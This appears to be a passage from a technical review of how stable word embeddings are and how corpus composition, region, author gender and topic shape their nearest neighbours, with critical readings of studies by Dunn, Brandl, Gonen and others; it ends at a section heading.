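Cosines can be much steadier than neighbour lists. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec 128 times on English Wikipedia, shuffling the text each time. The similarity of *cat* and *dog* was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs. Neighbour lists still change because many words have nearly equal cosines. In one run, the words ranked 9th to 15th for *momentum* had cosines between 0.576 and 0.564, and a typical cosine moved by about 0.01 from run to run. Two runs shared eight of the ten nearest neighbours and eleven of the nearest fifteen.

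The amount of noise depends on the method and its settings. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, compared five runs of each method on corpora of 41 to 49 million words. With FastText, about 90% of a word's neighbours stayed the same between runs. With Word2vec and GloVe, the figure stayed below 60%, even after 30 passes through the data. Adding dimensions made all three methods more stable up to about 300, and *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reports the same plateau in its review of work on word vectors. GloVe was especially unstable with few dimensions.

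Embeddings trained on small corpora are noisier. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno separated the sources of variation by training on the documents in a fixed order, in a shuffled order, and on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the corpus, drawn with replacement, so some documents appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Comparing bootstrap samples therefore shows how much the results depend on which documents happened to be in the corpus, which retraining alone does not show. In some cases, two samples gave entirely different lists of ten neighbours for the same word. Long documents increased the variation, since a name may occur dozens of times in one court opinion and nowhere else. They advise averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples.

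Predicting which words are noisy is harder. Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression to about 28 million comparisons involving 2,521 words. Part of speech was among the strongest factors: numerals kept 47% of their neighbours on average, nouns 30% and punctuation marks 22%. For word2vec, how early a word first appeared in the training text also mattered. Frequency alone explained under 1% of the variation, and all the factors together explained only 30%. Borah and colleagues did find that common words are more stable on average, though stability varied widely at every level of frequency.

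Brandl and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they used 50-dimensional vectors, the size at which GloVe is least stable. Their joint Wikipedia embedding shares 55% of its neighbours with the politics embedding, but a retrained copy of the joint embedding might not share many more with the original. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining 45% is due to the arts articles.

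### Chance also favours the larger subset

Noise changes the influence gap because it lowers the two overlaps by different amounts. The amounts differ because the joint corpus contains more of the larger subset's text, including the chance patterns in that text.

Suppose a corpus uses every word in the same way throughout, and someone splits it at random into one third and two thirds. A pair of words that co-occurs 30 times in the whole corpus should co-occur about 10 times in the smaller part and 20 times in the larger. Suppose the counts are 13 and 17 by chance. Scaling these counts up to the size of the whole corpus gives 39 for the smaller part, which is 9 too high, and 25.5 for the larger part, which is 4.5 too low.

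This two-to-one ratio holds for every random draw, because the joint count is a weighted average of the two scaled counts and so always lies twice as close to the one with twice the weight. The smaller part's embedding should therefore have less in common with the joint embedding, and the influence gap should be negative, even when usage doesn't differ between the parts. Real differences in usage produce a gap through the same weighted average, so only the gap's size, not its sign, can help separate the effect of usage from that of unequal weights.

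There is some direct evidence that the larger subsets have better embeddings. On the analogy test, Brandl and colleagues' politics vectors scored 19.4% and their arts vectors 7.5%. Part of that difference comes from topic, because politics articles mention more countries and capitals, which the test favours. The two *New York Times* subsets are more alike. When any of the ten nearest words could count as the answer, the later period scored 13.3% and the 1990s 9.3%, but both scored about 1.6% when only the nearest word counted.

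A random-split control would measure how much of the gap is chance. For the *New York Times* corpus it would go like this:

1. Pool the 95,441 articles, shuffle them, and deal them into piles of 33,383 and 62,058, keeping each article whole.
2. Train an embedding on each pile and one on all the articles together, with the original settings.
3. Compute the influence gap, and repeat the whole procedure perhaps twenty times with new shuffles.

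Both piles now contain the same mixture of periods, so any remaining gap comes from size and chance. If that gap averaged −0.15, only −0.06 of the reported −0.21 would need another explanation, whereas an average of −0.03 would leave −0.18 to explain. The control would also show how much the neighbours in two random piles overlap, for comparison with the 0.15 overlap between the two periods.

Nobody seems to have run this for the corpora of Brandl and colleagues, but others have done parts of it. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) compares embeddings of five downsampled versions of Wikipedia in each of 26 languages. In most languages, many words had relatively unstable neighbours. However, the study does not use samples of unequal size or include a joint embedding for comparison.

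Wendlandt and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether merging does more than add noise. They trained embeddings on each of five sections of the *New York Times*, such as sports and business, and on all five together. The joint embedding shared fewer neighbours with a section's embedding than retrained embeddings of that section shared with one another, so merging moved words further than retraining did. Some of that movement could be improvement, since the joint embedding was trained on several times as much text. But embeddings of different sections also agreed much less than embeddings of the same section, as expected if the sections use words differently.

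So corpus-composition bias is very probably present in the two corpora of Brandl and colleagues, but the averages of −0.21 and −0.27 probably overstate it. No one can say by how much until someone runs the control.

### Rotating one embedding onto another

Aligning two embeddings, like comparing neighbour lists, can deal with the problem of random rotation. Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues (2020), in *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora*, borrow a comparison with two cartographers who map the same country without a compass. Their maps agree except that one is rotated by an unknown angle. Alignment finds that angle, after which one can measure the distance between a word's vectors in the two embeddings.

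The usual method is orthogonal Procrustes. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of the same words in two embeddings, it looks for the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings them closest together:

$$Q = \arg\min_{Q} \lVert QX - Y \rVert \quad \text{with } Q \text{ orthogonal}$$

The solution has an exact formula, so this step adds no randomness. The cosine distance between a word's two vectors then measures how differently the two texts use the word.

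Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2020), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, argue for neighbour lists instead of alignment. Their main objection is that alignment tries to place every word on top of itself, including words whose usage differs. It may pull a changed word into place and align unchanged words less well as a result. Each word's score also depends on all the others through $Q$, which makes it hard to say why a particular word scored as different. In practice, names tend to move as a group between embeddings, and they fill the top of the list of changed words unless someone filters them out.

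A word's nearest neighbours in each corpus show how its meaning differs between them. In tweets by young celebrities, *dam* had neighbours such as *damm* and *mannnn*, while in tweets by older ones its neighbours included *dams*, *basin* and *river*. When Gonen and colleagues retrained their embeddings, comparing neighbour lists picked out the same changed words more consistently than alignment did on every pair of corpora they tried.

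This is good support for using neighbours, but with longer lists than Brandl and colleagues used. Gonen and colleagues compare the 1,000 nearest neighbours, and the advantage in stability was substantial for all their corpora only with lists of about 250 or more. Brandl and colleagues use at most 50. Their vocabularies of about 20,000 words are smaller than those of Gonen and colleagues, so they may need fewer than 1,000 neighbours, but probably more than five.

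The two methods' relative accuracy is less clear than their relative stability. Gonen and colleagues tested both on two small sets of German words for which people had judged how much the usage differed. For differences between general and specialised texts, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.86 for the neighbour method and 0.80 for alignment. For changes over time, it was 0.59 for the neighbour method and 0.81 for alignment, although the two were level on a second measure. Each comparison used only about twenty words, too few to establish which method is more accurate.

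Rettenmeier makes a more basic objection to neighbour overlap, which is that it depends mostly on how crowded a word's neighbourhood is and hardly at all on how much the word's own vector moves. He predicted each word's overlap between runs from its average cosines alone, assuming that every cosine was equally noisy. The predictions correlated with the measured overlaps at 0.97 or higher for all three methods in seven languages. Stability rankings also depend on $n$, the number of neighbours compared. For GloVe, ranking words with 5 neighbours and again with 50 gave a correlation of 0.63.

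Crowding should affect the influence gap less than it affects a single overlap, because both overlaps in the gap use the same joint list for a given word, so crowding in that list affects both. The subset lists can still differ in how crowded they are, so this only partly protects the gap.

To avoid neighbour lists, Rettenmeier compares a word's cosines with the entire vocabulary $V$:

$$d(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V}\left(\cos_1(w,u) - \cos_2(w,u)\right)^2}$$

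This measure needs neither a rotation nor a choice of $n$, but it has the opposite weakness of giving the most informative words too little weight. In a vocabulary of 20,000, the 50 words most informative about a word's meaning make up only 0.25% of the terms in the sum.

Adding up such differences over all words gives the global anchor method. In *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018) proved that its distance between two whole embeddings is between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that remains after alignment, provided the vectors spread evenly in all directions. When they compared Google Books embeddings for different years of the twentieth century, the alignment distance was between 0.77 and 0.86 of the anchor distance for every pair of years, within the predicted range of about 0.71 to 1. For whole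 corpora, then, choosing between the two methods is mostly a matter of convenience. The anchor method can compare embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, which alignment can't.

Bianchi and colleagues avoid the rotation by giving the subset embeddings the same coordinates from the start. Word2vec learns two tables of vectors, one for words as targets and one for words as context. The researchers train both on the whole collection, freeze one as a compass to fix the coordinates, and retrain the other on each subset separately. The method works best when the subsets share much of their vocabulary.

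The compass has a drawback for measuring corpus-composition bias because it is itself a joint embedding and leans toward the larger subset. The British vector for *pants* would therefore still depend on a mostly American vector for *braces*.

All these methods describe a word by one vector per subset, which mainly reflects its dominant sense. Montanelli and Periti (2023), in *A Survey on Contextualised Semantic Shift Detection*, give the example of *rock*, whose musical sense broadened to include a way of life while the stone sense stayed the same. For this reason, research on changes of meaning has largely moved to contextual models, which produce one vector per occurrence. A researcher can then cluster the occurrences and count how many in each cluster come from each period. The same procedure could find a minority use in any subset. However, it describes only the texts, so a researcher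 still has to examine a static joint vector to learn how they affected it.

### Common words look alike

Cosine similarity also depends on how often words occur, regardless of their meaning. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by shuffling all the words of English Wikipedia. Every word kept its frequency but lost its real contexts, so no pair should have been more similar than any other. Yet frequent words had high similarities with one another in word2vec, GloVe and fastText. The pattern persisted in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

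In GloVe vectors trained on the normal text, words were more similar to words of about the same frequency than to much rarer or more common ones. This could distort neighbour overlap. In the invented corpus of American and British English, *queue* is 36 times as frequent in the British text. Even if Americans and Britons used it the same way, its American neighbours would tend to be rarer words than its British ones, so the two lists would differ.

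The random-split control would not detect this, because a random split gives every word the same relative frequency in both parts. A second control could detect it by randomly deleting sentences that contain *queue* from the British text until the word's relative frequency is the same in both subsets.

Valentini and colleagues ran a very similar test on bias scores. They scored each word by its cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he*, then removed sentences containing *he* at random. The count of *he* fell in steps from about 12 million to 10,000, while *she* stayed at around 3.5 million. The scores changed even though the remaining sentences used *he* no differently than before. In fastText, every word eventually scored as female. In GloVe, common words moved toward *she* and rare ones toward *he*, until *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. Scores comparing *african*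 with *european* and *rich* with *poor* shifted in the same way.

If women are mentioned less often in one subset than in another, the two subsets' stereotype association scores may differ for that reason alone, even if women are described the same way in both.

### Error bars for GloVe vectors

Rare words also have less certain vectors, and standard training gives no sign of this. GloVe-V, a method from Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, puts an error bar on each one. It treats the finished context vectors and constants as fixed. Finding a word's vector then becomes an ordinary weighted regression, in which the data are the logarithms of the word's co-occurrence counts. Regression comes with a formula for the uncertainty of its result:

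$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2 \left( \sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\, \tilde{w}_j \tilde{w}_j^{\top} \right)^{-1}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared error remaining for word $i$, adjusted for the number of dimensions. The sum runs over the words that co-occur with word $i$, using GloVe's weights $f$. A word with many frequently observed contexts has a large sum, so its uncertainty, the inverse of that sum, is small.

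Researchers can use $\Sigma_i$ to calculate an interval for a cosine or a bias score, or they can draw random vectors from the estimated distribution and recompute the result for each draw. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the three health-care occupations nearest to *doctor*, which include *surgeon* and *dentist*, were statistically indistinguishable. A score for anti-Asian bias showed no significant trend across the decades. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend testing earlier reports of such trends in the same way.

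Applied to subset embeddings, the method would give wider intervals for the smaller subset and show which words have neighbours based on only a few sentences. It could not replace the random-split control, because the intervals cover only uncertainty from sparse counts, not retraining noise or the choice of documents. They also require a word to have more distinct context words than the vectors have dimensions. In an archive of *New York Times* articles, 96% of words met that condition with 50 dimensions but only 36% with 300. A researcher with a small subset therefore has to choose between longer vectors, which vary less from run to run, and shorter ones, which allow error bars for more words.

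## Regional varieties of English

Two embeddings trained on English from different regions share far fewer nearest neighbours than two trained on English from the same region. The best evidence comes from Dunn's *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (2023). Unlike Brandl and colleagues, Dunn measured retraining noise alongside the regional differences. Dialect probably explains part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much, because texts from different regions also differ in subject matter, the names they mention and the people who write them.

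### Four varieties, twenty embeddings

Dunn built four corpora of a billion words each: North America (the United States and Canada), Europe (the United Kingdom and Ireland), South Asia (India and Pakistan) and Africa (Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, Gabon and Mali). Each corpus is half web pages and half tweets, so differences between web pages and tweets cannot be mistaken for differences between regions.

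He shuffled each corpus five times and trained fastText's version of skip-gram on every ordering, with 100 numbers per vector and the same random seed throughout. For 16,812 words he then compared the 50 nearest neighbours across pairs of embeddings, some from the same variety and some from different ones. The average overlaps were:

| | Europe | North America | Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
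| Europe | 74.1% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| North America | | 74.0% | 20.3% | 22.0% |
| Africa | | | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| South Asia | | | | 72.8% |

When Dunn retrains embeddings on the same corpus in a new order, a word keeps about 37 of its 50 nearest neighbours. It keeps about 13 between embeddings trained on European and North American text, and about 10 between those trained on African text and text from any other region. These regional differences are much larger than those from shuffling alone.

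Dunn trained each variety separately, with no joint embedding, so the experiment establishes only a precondition for corpus-composition bias, that the subsets yield different vectors when trained alone. His corpora would suit a test of the bias itself because they are equal in size. A researcher could combine 900 million North American words with 100 million European ones, train on the mixture, and check whether the share of a word's occurrences in each subset predicts how far its vector leans toward that subset's. *Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter* (2021) could support a similar test in Spanish, since it has fastText vectors for each of 26 Spanish-speaking countries and a joint embedding trained on all the tweets. It uses the joint embedding to show that regional vectors perform differently on regional tasks, rather than to examine which countries the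 joint vectors resemble.

### Which words differ

Some of Dunn's examples, with North America as the point of comparison:

| | North America, retrained | Europe | Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *posh* | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| *daft* | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| *queue* | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *justice* | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| *dictatorship* | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
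| *twelve* | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

None of the 50 neighbours of *posh* in North American text is also a neighbour in European text. Dunn attributes this to different senses of the word. Brand names may also contribute, since Poshmark is a North American site for second-hand clothes. In Dunn's interpretation, *justice* has a similar sense everywhere but refers to different courts and cases.

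Dunn fitted a regression for each variety to find out which kinds of words vary, using a word's average overlap with the other three varieties as the outcome. Function words such as *of* and *and* had 10 to 13 percentage points more overlap than the model otherwise predicted, and adverbs had 7 to 9 points more. Overlap was also higher for words about the body (*pain*, *ache*), by about 4 points, and words about science (*biologist*), by 2 to 4. It was lower for names, by 5 to 6 points, and for words about housing or travel (*pew*, *turnpike*), by about 2. Concrete words varied more than abstract ones, with overlap falling about 1.7 points for each step up a five-point concreteness scale. Dunn attributes this to differences in the things themselves, since *cookie*, for example, refers to slightly different foods in different countries.

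The penalty for concreteness also applies to food words, and it offsets much of their separate gain of 2 to 3 points. The food words in Dunn's list average 4.2 on the concreteness scale, compared with 3.1 for the whole list, which amounts to a penalty of about 1.9 points.

These effects are small compared with the overall drop of about 50 points between varieties. Even function words, the most stable group, overlap much less across varieties than they do after retraining alone. Dunn's figures fit better with variation across almost the whole vocabulary, somewhat stronger in some parts, than with his description of it as concentrated in certain parts.

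The regression also does not account for how much each word's neighbours change through retraining alone. *Posh* keeps 66% of its neighbours when the North American corpus is retrained, and *twelve* keeps 94%. A group of words that is unstable under retraining will also have low overlap between regions, whether or not the regions use those words differently. Correcting for this would change little for *posh*, whose overlap between regions is zero, but it could change the result for an effect of two points, as with housing.

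### Dialect, subject matter and local names

Dunn's baseline uses the same documents in a different order, while his comparison between regions uses entirely different documents. Embeddings trained on two separate billion-word samples of North American English would presumably agree on less than 74% of neighbours. Dunn did not measure this effect of changing the documents, but it should be weaker than in the small corpora of Antoniak and Mimno, at least for common words.

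Differences in subject matter may also explain why word vectors vary by region. People in Lagos and Toronto write about different elections, sports and weather, so a word's neighbours would differ even if everyone spoke identical English. They also differed between sections of the *New York Times*, which shared an editor and a city. An engineer who wants vectors for Nigerian users may not care whether dialect or topic is the cause, because a model trained on Canadian text would work badly for them in either case. The cause matters to linguists and to anyone trying to fix the problem, because changing the mix of topics might help as much as changing the mix of countries.

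Local names can shift learned word meanings, as some examples from New Zealand show. Wong (2026), in *Language, Place, and Social Media*, trained word2vec on posts from New Zealand communities on Reddit and tracked 13 items whose meanings users had described as local. Only three shifted over time as expected. *Chippy* showed one of the clearest changes, from a potato chip to the nickname of a former prime minister. *Snapper* moved from a transport card back to the fish. New Zealanders did use the words in these ways, so a vector that missed these uses would be worse for New Zealand text. But most people would not call these changes dialect, because they came from references to a politician and a ticketing system.

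The labels on the text are uncertain too. The web pages Dunn uses come from a collection that assigns each page to a country by the ending of its address, such as .ca for Canada. *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* (2024) explains that a corpus from Australia therefore contains text by whoever is writing there now, including recent immigrants. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) adds that some groups within each area contribute more text than others.

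The difficulty is more serious for the African corpus. Gabon and Mali supply 200 million of its 500 million web words, although French is the usual written language in both countries. Kenya, where English is an official language, supplies one million. For years anyone in the world could register a .ga or .ml address for free, so much of the "Gabonese" and "Malian" English may have come from elsewhere. The three lowest overlaps in Dunn's results all involve Africa, and misattributed pages could partly explain this.

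### British and American English

In *Fake it Till You Make it*, Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2021) looked for individual words that differ between British and American English. They trained word2vec on the British National Corpus and the Corpus of Contemporary American English, then rotated one embedding onto the other. Their method, S4-D, has no labelled examples to learn from, so it makes its own. It creates examples of changed words by adding a quarter of an unrelated word's vector to a word's British vector. The words used as fixed points for the rotation serve as examples of unchanged words. A small neural network trained on these examples then uses real words' British and American vectors to classify them as changed or unchanged.

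S4-D correctly marked *chips*, *biscuit* and *semi* as words whose meanings differ between British and American English (a semi is a house in Britain and a truck in America). It also correctly matched different words with the same meaning, such as *petrol* and *gas*, or *queue* and *line*. The *queue* result is compatible with Dunn's low overlap for that word, because Dunn compared *queue* with itself across varieties of English, while this test compares it with its American equivalent.

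The overall scores are less convincing. S4-D's best accuracy was 0.70, against 0.44 or less for fixed thresholds on cosine distance. But a rival method that labeled nearly every item unchanged got 30% right, so about 72% of the test items must have been changed, and labeling every item changed would have scored about 0.72. The published lists are more even, with 78 changed words and 67 unchanged pairs, so some items evidently dropped out. Also, the British texts date from 1960 to 1993 and the American ones from 1990 to 2012, so a word could look American merely because it is recent.

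When Gruppi and colleagues replaced word2vec with fastText, S4-D's best accuracy fell to 0.59. They attribute the drop to fastText's vectors for fragments of spelling, which carry information unrelated to context. Dunn's method also uses such vectors. They draw similarly spelled words together in every variety, so the overlaps Dunn found between regions might have been even lower without them.

Training on a mixture of British and American text is rarer. In *DialectGram*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about two million American tweets and one million British ones, without country labels. The model can give a word several vectors, one for each sense it detects. For *flat*, it found one sense near *kitchen*, *shower* and *window*, and another near *shoes*, *problems* and *temperatures*. Jiang and colleagues then counted how often each sense occurred in each country's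 tweets and used those frequencies to weight an average of the sense vectors, producing a British and an American vector for the word.

This is close to a practical application of Arora and colleagues' averaging theorem. It also shows that a two-to-one mixture need not erase the minority sense if the word can have more than one vector. Jiang and colleagues do not report what an ordinary single vector for *flat* would look like in the same corpus.

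Their test set had equal numbers of words with and without a known difference in meaning, so guessing would score 0.50. DialectGram scored 0.67. An older method, GEODIST, scored 0.64, a difference of four words out of 171. GEODIST, from *Freshman or Fresher?* (2015), needs to know the regions in advance. It learns one shared vector per word and adds a correction for each region $r$:

$$\phi_r(w) = \delta_{\text{main}}(w) + \delta_r(w)$$

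GEODIST found no significant difference for *pants*, which says something about how hard the task is with tweets.

### How far web text departs from world population

Which way a joint embedding leans depends partly on where the text on the web comes from. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, compared population with 16.65 billion words of web pages and 4.14 billion words of tweets, in all languages. Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, describes a later version of the web collection, with 423 billion words. Five of the sixteen regions:

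| | World population | Web, earlier | Web, later | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 33.6% | 19.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 12.2% | 8.5% |

India was almost absent from the earlier web corpus, with a share 17.3 percentage points below its share of the world's population. North America's low figures are misleading because both versions of the corpus leave out .com addresses, which belong to no country and which Americans use heavily. Ordinary web corpora, including those used to train large language models, do contain text from .com sites.

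Internet access and income explain some of the imbalance. In the later version, the number of words per country had a correlation of 0.43 with population. When Dunn multiplied population by the share of people online and by income per person, the correlation rose to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between countries. The role of income is less certain, because in the earlier version weighting population by income lowered the correlation with web text from 0.39 to 0.28 but raised the correlation with tweets from 0.39 to 0.60. Dunn and Adams suggested that this was because Twitter represented wealthier people.

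Much of the rest depends on how the collector works. Word counts per country in the two versions correlate at only 0.29, even though both draw on the same public archive of web pages. The later version covers more alphabets and allows more pages per country. The higher page limit helped Western Europe most.

Collectors can check a regional corpus by comparing two sources from the same country. *Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (2021) argues that web pages and tweets should have a stable relationship if both represent the local variety. In Dunn's later collection, the rank correlation between word frequencies on the web and on Twitter was 0.78 for Canada, 0.73 for the United States and 0.64 for the United Kingdom, but only 0.51 for Australia.

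### Balancing by population

Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, aimed to correct the imbalance between countries. They set each country's target share of a corpus to its share of the people who use that language online. A program then removed text, 1,000 words at a time, from the country furthest above its target until the corpus reached the desired size. This produced 50 corpora in 48 languages, with English divided into three groups: countries where it is the traditional majority language, former colonies such as India and Nigeria, and everywhere else.

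The resulting corpora are more even across countries than the raw web but far from proportional to population. In the corpus for traditionally English-speaking countries, Ireland supplies 25.0% of the words, Australia 0.5%, and the United States, which has more than sixty times as many people as Ireland, 24.5%. In the Spanish corpus, Cuba supplies slightly more than Mexico. Timor-Leste, where hardly anyone speaks Spanish, supplies nearly twice as much as Guatemala, presumably because of who registers its web addresses.

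Dunn and Adams then tested whether balancing a corpus by country changes its word vectors. For 36 of the corpora, they compared word2vec embeddings with embeddings trained on unbalanced web text. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each embedding, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on either. Most languages scored between 0.16 and 0.22. Two lists of ten that share $m$ words contain $20 - m$ different words, so these scores correspond to about three shared neighbours out of ten (Dunn and Adams say two). They judged this overlap too low to be explained by retraining noise, although they based that judgement on earlier work and did not retrain their own embeddings.

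The paper concludes that balancing by population has a substantial effect, but its own figures count against this. If the effect were substantial, the balanced and unbalanced embeddings should agree much better for a language whose text comes almost entirely from one country, where there is hardly anything to balance, than for a language spread over many countries. The figures do not show this difference.

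| | Share from largest country | Score | Shared neighbours out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 98.7% | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| Bulgarian | 98.1% | 0.17 | 2.9 |
| Estonian | 98.7% | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| Finnish | 97.0% | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| Russian | 8.8% | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| French | 16.9% | 0.17 | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 0.19 | 3.2 |

The Estonian corpus was too small to trim, yet its score is practically the same as the score for Spanish. Unbalanced web English has word frequencies most like those of the corpus from traditionally English-speaking countries (0.71) and least like those of the corpus from former colonies (0.61), but the neighbour scores run in the opposite order (0.19 and 0.21). Most of the disagreement between the embeddings must therefore come from something other than geography, such as different web pages, cleaning or training settings.

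This is also a reason for caution about Dunn's later experiment. Two embeddings of Finnish, nearly all of it from Finland, share about 34% of neighbours, while his European and North American embeddings share 27%. The figures are not directly comparable, since the methods and list lengths differ and Dunn collected his four corpora in one consistent way. Still, a large drop in overlap can occur with almost no change of region. A useful control would randomly divide whole web sites and Twitter users from one region into two corpora and compare the embeddings trained on them. This would show how much of Dunn's drop from 74% to 27% can occur without a difference in dialect.

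## Author gender, time period and topic

Splitting a corpus by author gender or time period usually splits it by topic as well, because women and men often write about different things and the news changes from decade to decade. Embeddings trained on the parts differ, but how much of the difference comes from gender or period itself is much less certain.

### Novels by women and men

Grayson, Mulvany and colleagues, in *Exploring the Role of Gender in 19th Century Fiction*, studied 48 British and Irish novels, 22 by eleven women and 26 by eighteen men. The women's novels contain 2.7 million words, 46% of the total. The researchers listed gendered words such as *she*, *husband* and *gentleman* and tagged each occurrence with the author's gender, so that *she* in a woman's novel and *she* in a man's novel became two separate words. They then trained word2vec once on all the novels. This placed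 both versions of *she* in the same vector space, so there was no need to align two embeddings.

The cosine between the two versions of a word shows how similarly women and men used it. *Fellow* had the most similar pair of vectors and *husband* the least similar. Some of the nearest neighbours, with characters' names removed:

| | In women's novels | In men's novels |
|---|---|---|
| *he* | *she*, *him*, *vaguely*, *nervously*, *trembling* | *she*, *him*, *himself*, *his*, *it* |
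| *her* | *shrinking*, *sobs*, *trembling*, *flutter* | *she*, *him*, *his* |
| *gentleman* | *lady*, *farmer*, *clergyman*, *bachelor*, *barrister* | *soldier*, *lady*, *officer*, *magistrate*, *colonel* |

An ordinary embedding would have one vector for *her*, blending the two uses. Its neighbour list might include *sobs*, but a reader could not tell from the list that the association came mainly from women's novels.

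But the tagging exaggerates the separation. The women's *she* never occurs near the men's *he*, because no novel contains both. The women's *he* and *him* therefore share contexts that the men's versions cannot have, which draws each set of pronouns together, much as British-only words draw together in a mixed corpus. The pronouns would separate to some extent even if the novels had been tagged at random. This probably helps explain why the men's pronouns formed one cluster and most of the women's another. It doesn't directly explain *sobs* and *trembling*, which carry no tags.

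In a corpus of only 29 authors, a single author can also have a large effect. The women's family words, such as *daughters* and *sisters*, lay among characters' names that came mostly from Jane Austen's novels. One could check for this by shuffling the gender labels among the authors, keeping each author's novels together, and retraining many times. If the embeddings for random groups of eleven and eighteen authors often differed as much on *husband*, the original difference would be weak evidence about gender. The period when each author wrote may matter too, and Grayson and colleagues planned a larger corpus to separate its effect from that of gender.

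### What people answer when prompted

People in a word-association survey all respond to the same words, whereas novelists choose their subjects. In *Demographic-Aware Word Associations*, Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea gave people in India and the United States 286 words and asked for the first word that each brought to mind. After removing careless respondents, they kept equal numbers of women and men from each country. For *bath*, men mostly said *water*, American women *bubble* and Indian women *soap*. For *health*, Indians tended to say *wealth*, while Americans more often said *good* or *sick*.

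To find out how distinctive the groups were, Garimella and colleagues tried to guess each respondent's country and gender from all of that person's answers. They guessed the country correctly 94% of the time. They guessed gender correctly 60% of the time with a standard list of 99 words and 56% with the full list, compared with 50% for random guessing. The full list even included 100 words the researchers had chosen because a classifier could tell women's uses of them from men's.

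Another comparison points to a larger gender difference. On the standard list, a man gave one of other men's ten most common answers 79% of the time and one of women's ten most common answers 63% of the time. For the single most common answer, the figures were 23% and 22%. But the paper also reports that the ten most common answers cover about 62% of responses, which is hard to reconcile with the 79%.

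The researchers then tested whether embeddings could predict these answers. They trained skip-gram on blogs by 1,818 women and 1,818 men, with at most 50 posts per author and a limit on the number from any one year. In one version, they tagged the target word with the blogger's gender but not the context words, which avoids the artificial separation in the study of novels. To score an embedding, they took the word nearest to the prompt and divided the number of people who gave that word by the number who gave the most popular answer. Tagging raised the score from 0.11 to 0.13 for men and from 0.13 to 0.14 for women. These gains are small, and the researchers did not compare them with results from randomly assigned tags.

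### Vectors for demographic groups on Reddit

In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) used much more text. They searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am 25 years old" and found about 62,000 users who had revealed at least two of gender, age, location and religion. Like GEODIST, their model learns a general vector for each word from everyone's text, plus an adjustment for each group.

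In the embeddings for men, the neighbours of *blush* included *smile*, *chortle* and *swoon*, while in those for women they were *eyeshadow*, *bronzer* and *lipstick*. For users under 30, *health* was near the video-game terms *regen* and *mana*, while for older users it was near *care*, *reform* and *insurance*.

Most of the users were men, but a single vector for *blush* would still reflect women's usage more than men's if most occurrences of the word came from women.

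Welch and colleagues also fed the vectors to a language model and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Vectors supplied | Users with two or more attributes known | Users with all four known |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 116.0 | 112.1 |
| General and gender | 109.4 | 109.9 |
| General and location | 109.7 | 112.9 |
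| General and all four | 107.7 | 109.1 |

Location vectors help as much as gender vectors in the first column, but most of that gain probably has little to do with where people live. Location was unknown for 83% of the users in that column, so their text got the adjustment for "unknown", and the location vectors didn't help at all for the users whose location was always known. Much of the gain from gender may likewise have little to do with gender. Welch and colleagues suggest that withholding a piece of information may itself be revealing. Another possible explanation is that a second set of vectors helps if it comes from plenty of text, whatever its label. The drop of 2.2 points in the second column is better evidence for an effect of gender, though it comes from only 354 users.

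The results also suggest that the smaller group does not always get the worse model. Before demographic vectors were added, the model predicted women's comments better than men's (perplexity of 100.9 versus 113.5), even though most of the sample came from men. Women's comments may simply have been easier to predict.

The effect of topic on these comparisons is clearer in Twitter data. Gonen and colleagues found that *clutch*, *keeper* and *gp* were among the words whose neighbours differed most between male and female authors. *Clutch* was near *layups* and *game-winning* in men's tweets and near *gown* and *handbag* in women's. *Keeper* meant a goalkeeper in men's tweets and someone worth keeping in women's, while *gp* referred to motor racing in men's tweets and to doctors in women's. A woman tweeting about basketball would presumably use *clutch* just as a man does. *Bra* is different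 because in men's tweets it was a spelling of *bro*, with neighbours such as *bruh* and *homie*.

### A century of decades

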